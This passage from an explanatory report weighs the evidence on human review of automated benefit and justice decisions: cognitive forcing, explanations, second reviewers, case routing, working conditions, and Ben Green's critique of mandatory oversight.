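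Independent-first review is meant to make reviewers think before the machine's answer can influence them. It is one of a group of techniques called cognitive forcing, which interrupt quick, intuitive judgement so that people reason more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these techniques to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

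In the best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked which of about ten ingredients to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion. The researchers counted all three as forcing.

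| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people caught, but it didn't improve their overall results, and they still did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing group chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from people rejecting more of the AI's suggestions, rather than getting better at telling which ones were wrong.

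The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that forming a judgement first works better than waiting half a minute. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An office that asks its staff which design they prefer may therefore choose the wrong one.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. But in Agudo and colleagues' own mock trials, the advantage mostly disappeared once people saw the machine's wrong rating. In their second experiment, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared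 with 29.5% of those who saw the rating first. The heart-sound experiment found no benefit from judging first.

A reviewer's judgement from before they see the AI's answer can still be useful if the office doesn't let that answer replace it. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that the person decide first, with the AI as a second opinion, and that a third party settle disagreements. But someone then has to decide every case from scratch, which removes much of the reason for buying the software.

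Asking people to make more effort doesn't reliably help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people talked to a manipulative chatbot that made recommendations such as a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. They followed 71.7% of its recommendations without protection and 53.7% when a simple warning appeared at the right moment. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. The paper also cites a study of 373 people in which cognitive forcing failed to protect them from a biased AI's influence when they judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

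Reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to whether such a technique works. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a case with or without an exercise meant to counter bias. The physicians believed the exercise helped, but it didn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

### Explanations and confidence figures

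An explanation helps a reviewer find an error if checking the explanation is easier than making the decision again. For example, a handler who reads "Refused because employment ended on 3 March, according to the employer's form" can compare the date with the dismissal letter, but "Refused because the claimant doesn't meet the work requirement" gives him nothing to check. *AI Watchdog* cites research with 731 people in which explanations reduced mistaken reliance on the AI only when checking was easier than solving the problem. This supports the idea that radiologists do well with AI because they can look at the spot it marks.

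An explanation that is easy to understand can still make reviewers less accurate. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a mistaken assumption. It describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

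Another approach is to give people only part of the explanation, so that they have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made them rely less on wrong suggestions.

In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence as well as its explanation did no better than those who saw only the explanation, even though showing confidence seems an obvious way to help reviewers focus on doubtful cases.

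Michaela Benk and Tim Miller found a less visible effect in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people without AI did. Their threshold was about 0.19 standard deviations lower with a bare recommendation, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Another group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation, and their threshold stayed close to that of people without AI.

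Accuracy was about the same in every group, but more of the errors came from accepting themes that weren't there. In a benefits office, a similar shift could lead to more wrong refusals and fewer wrong payments without changing the total number of errors.

The lower threshold wasn't necessarily a mistake, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Word puzzles are also very different from benefit claims. Still, people who knew more about the task were no less prone to the shift. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept the original threshold, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation.

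The wording of a reliability figure may also matter. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which emphasising an AI's risk of error protected people from its biases better than emphasising its accuracy. An office could therefore tell handlers that the software gets 4 refusals in 100 wrong, rather than saying it is 96% accurate.

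### A second reviewer

A second reviewer usually works from the same file as the first, so both can miss an error that the file doesn't show. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors independently, the share that both miss should be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Suppose instead that 25 of 100 wrong refusals contain no sign of the error because the dismissal letter is missing. Each reviewer misses those 25 and a fifth of the other 75, which still makes 40. If their misses among the 75 are independent, both reviewers miss 3 of them as well as the 25, or 28% of the total.

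Deference raises the miss rate further. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague approved the refusal, and half the time she accepts that decision without checking the case, the two of them miss 34% of errors. If she always accepts it, they miss 40%, and the office gains nothing from paying a second reviewer.

The office also needs a rule for disagreements. The table uses the earlier example of a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 4% of right decisions, in an office where 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong. It assumes that every reviewer has these same rates and that their mistakes are unrelated.

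| Rule | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 380 | 580 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 80 | 745 | 825 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 320 | 15 | 335 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 176 | 44 | 220 |

Letting either reviewer override the software achieves the 16% miss rate but produces the most wrong decisions, because two people overturn more correct decisions than one person does. Asking a third person to settle disagreements gives the best result. At four minutes per review, this approach takes about 1,400 hours instead of 670, and the benefit shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

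The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". Either the second person checks the first person's decision, or each judges the case without knowing what the other decided. In its 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, the EDPS asks for independent oversight by more than one person when a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. It also asks organisations to record how often reviewers disagree and to have a procedure for breaking ties.

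These recommendations fit the calculation, but the calculation doesn't show how independent real reviewers are. A very low rate of disagreement would be a warning sign, though it could also mean the cases are easy.

### Sending only some cases to a person

An office can give reviewers more time per case by sending them only those where the software is unsure or a mistake would be expensive. It can combine the two criteria by multiplying the chance of an error by the harm it would do. A refusal with a 2% chance of wrongly costing someone €2,000 in rent has an expected cost of €40. A payment with a 20% chance of being €50 too high has an expected cost of €10, so the refusal should go to a reviewer first even though the software is more certain about it.

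In the earlier example, the office picked out 2,000 of its 10,000 decisions, 15% of which were wrong. At four minutes each, checking them takes 133 hours, compared with 667 hours for all 10,000. If the office kept all its staff, they could spend 20 minutes on each case, which is long enough to phone an employer.

But the other 8,000 decisions contained 200 errors that no reviewer saw. The software probably had high confidence in many of these decisions. If an employer reports the wrong leaving date and everything else in the file is consistent with it, nothing in the file would lower the software's confidence. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will automatically refer unusual cases to a person. Even if it detects uncertainty, somebody has to design it to stop and refer the case, for instance when a claimant's income records conflict with the income she declared.

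The Swedish breast-screening trial, which found more cancers with less reading by radiologists, is encouraging evidence for a milder version of this approach. Its software sent the mammograms it rated riskiest to two radiologists and most of the others to one, so a person still looked at every mammogram.

A random sample of the confident decisions can show roughly how many of them are wrong. If the office samples 400 of the 8,000, it should expect about 10 errors. The reviewer with a 60% catch rate would correct 6 of these but also overturn about 16 right decisions, so an ordinary review of the sample would add more errors than it removed. The office needs to investigate the sampled cases more thoroughly, and use them mainly to learn what kinds of errors occur among the confident decisions. The EDPS points out that samples usually come from decisions that have already taken effect, so the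 people affected may already have been harmed.

### Time, training and authority

Changes to the reviewer's screen will do little if the organisation rewards approval. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Officials were responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because their managers' targets rewarded the number of notices issued rather than their accuracy.

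The two EDPS documents make many recommendations about working conditions, and the evidence for them varies. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions. Reviewers need enough time to read the file, but it is less clear whether giving them eight minutes instead of four would help them catch more errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

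Both documents recommend training with examples of the system's failures. The 2025 paper cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. But in the emissions experiment, people did about equally well whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. General training against bias has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who received such training made fewer diagnostic errors, and another study in which similar training didn't help medical students.

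The checklist includes easy-to-reach override buttons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the emissions experiment as evidence that extra effort discourages people from correcting AI errors. But the extra effort also discouraged mistaken overrides, so an easier override may mainly make people less cautious about overriding. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the system is wrong.

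In research on visual search, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common, which indirectly supports the recommendation to insert simulated errors. Simulated errors could therefore keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance, although alert reviewers may also overturn more correct decisions.

Evidence about authority and protection from penalties comes mainly from workplaces rather than experiments. The checklist recommends that reviewers be able to stop the whole system without risking reprisals. In Poland, clerks had the legal power to change job seekers' profiles, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The fear of losing a job would be hard to reproduce in an experiment, so the lack of experimental evidence is a weak reason to ignore the recommendation.

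Reviewers also need a task that seems worth doing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists were asked to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear role, more insight into how the AI graded, and contact with other reviewers. The study recorded their experiences rather than how many errors they caught, so it can't show that these changes would improve the grading.

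Many tests of these remedies use people with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their own work, and the four studies that found no bias all tested experts on such tasks. A technique that makes bored online workers pay attention may therefore do little for a conscientious case handler, whose main problem may be that a letter is missing from the file.

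### Can requiring review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that mandatory review can do harm even when the reviewers try hard. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that most evidence contradicts the documents' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The promise of review then reassures legislators and the public about bad systems that they might otherwise reject.

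One of Green's examples is the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the sentencing judge would have imposed it anyway. Green finds this reasoning circular. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any.

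He also argues that mandatory review shifts blame onto lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and its suppliers had far more influence than the detective over whether the police used it.

Green wants agencies to justify a system before they adopt it, though he doesn't propose letting software decide alone. He says agencies should first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software might reasonably count the weeks a claimant has worked, but would be much less suitable for deciding whether to cut a sick person's benefit.

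If the agency still wants to combine software with human review, it must show that the combination works. Green suggests experiments first with laypeople, to find obvious problems, and then with the officials who would do the job. The agency would then publish its evidence and could use the system only after public review and approval. It would also have to keep monitoring how officials use the system.

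Such tests are hard to do well. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that the design of an experiment can bias the people in it and so change the measured effect of the software. For example, a handler who knows that researchers are watching may decide cases more carefully than usual. An agency could then approve a form of review that works only during the trial.

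The main reply to Green is that imperfect review is better than none. Even a reviewer who catches only one error in five does more good than harm if they rarely overturn correct decisions. Green acknowledges that the call workers in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low. Michigan's fraud findings show what can happen without a reviewer.

This is a good argument for keeping reviewers in a system already in use, but a weaker one for adopting a new system. Suppose an office makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year by hand and is considering software that would make 2,000. If the promise of review persuades the office to buy the software, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors (800) without introducing any, claimants will still face 1,200 wrong decisions a year, 200 more than before.

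According to both Green and the EDPS checklist, review can't make up for a bad system. The checklist says that an organisation shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. But reviewers who miss most errors will seldom intervene, so the worst systems could pass this test unless the organisation measures the system's errors separately.

Supporters of review also argue that it preserves accountability. Faas and colleagues give this as an ethical reason for human oversight, along with keeping human judgement in decisions about people's lives. Even if an official catches few errors, a claimant can ask him for his reasons, but the answer means little unless the official had the information and authority to decide differently. Green's proposal is compatible with this accountability. The handler would still answer for how he treated the claimant, while the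 head of the office would answer for choosing the software and for the evidence that handlers could oversee it.
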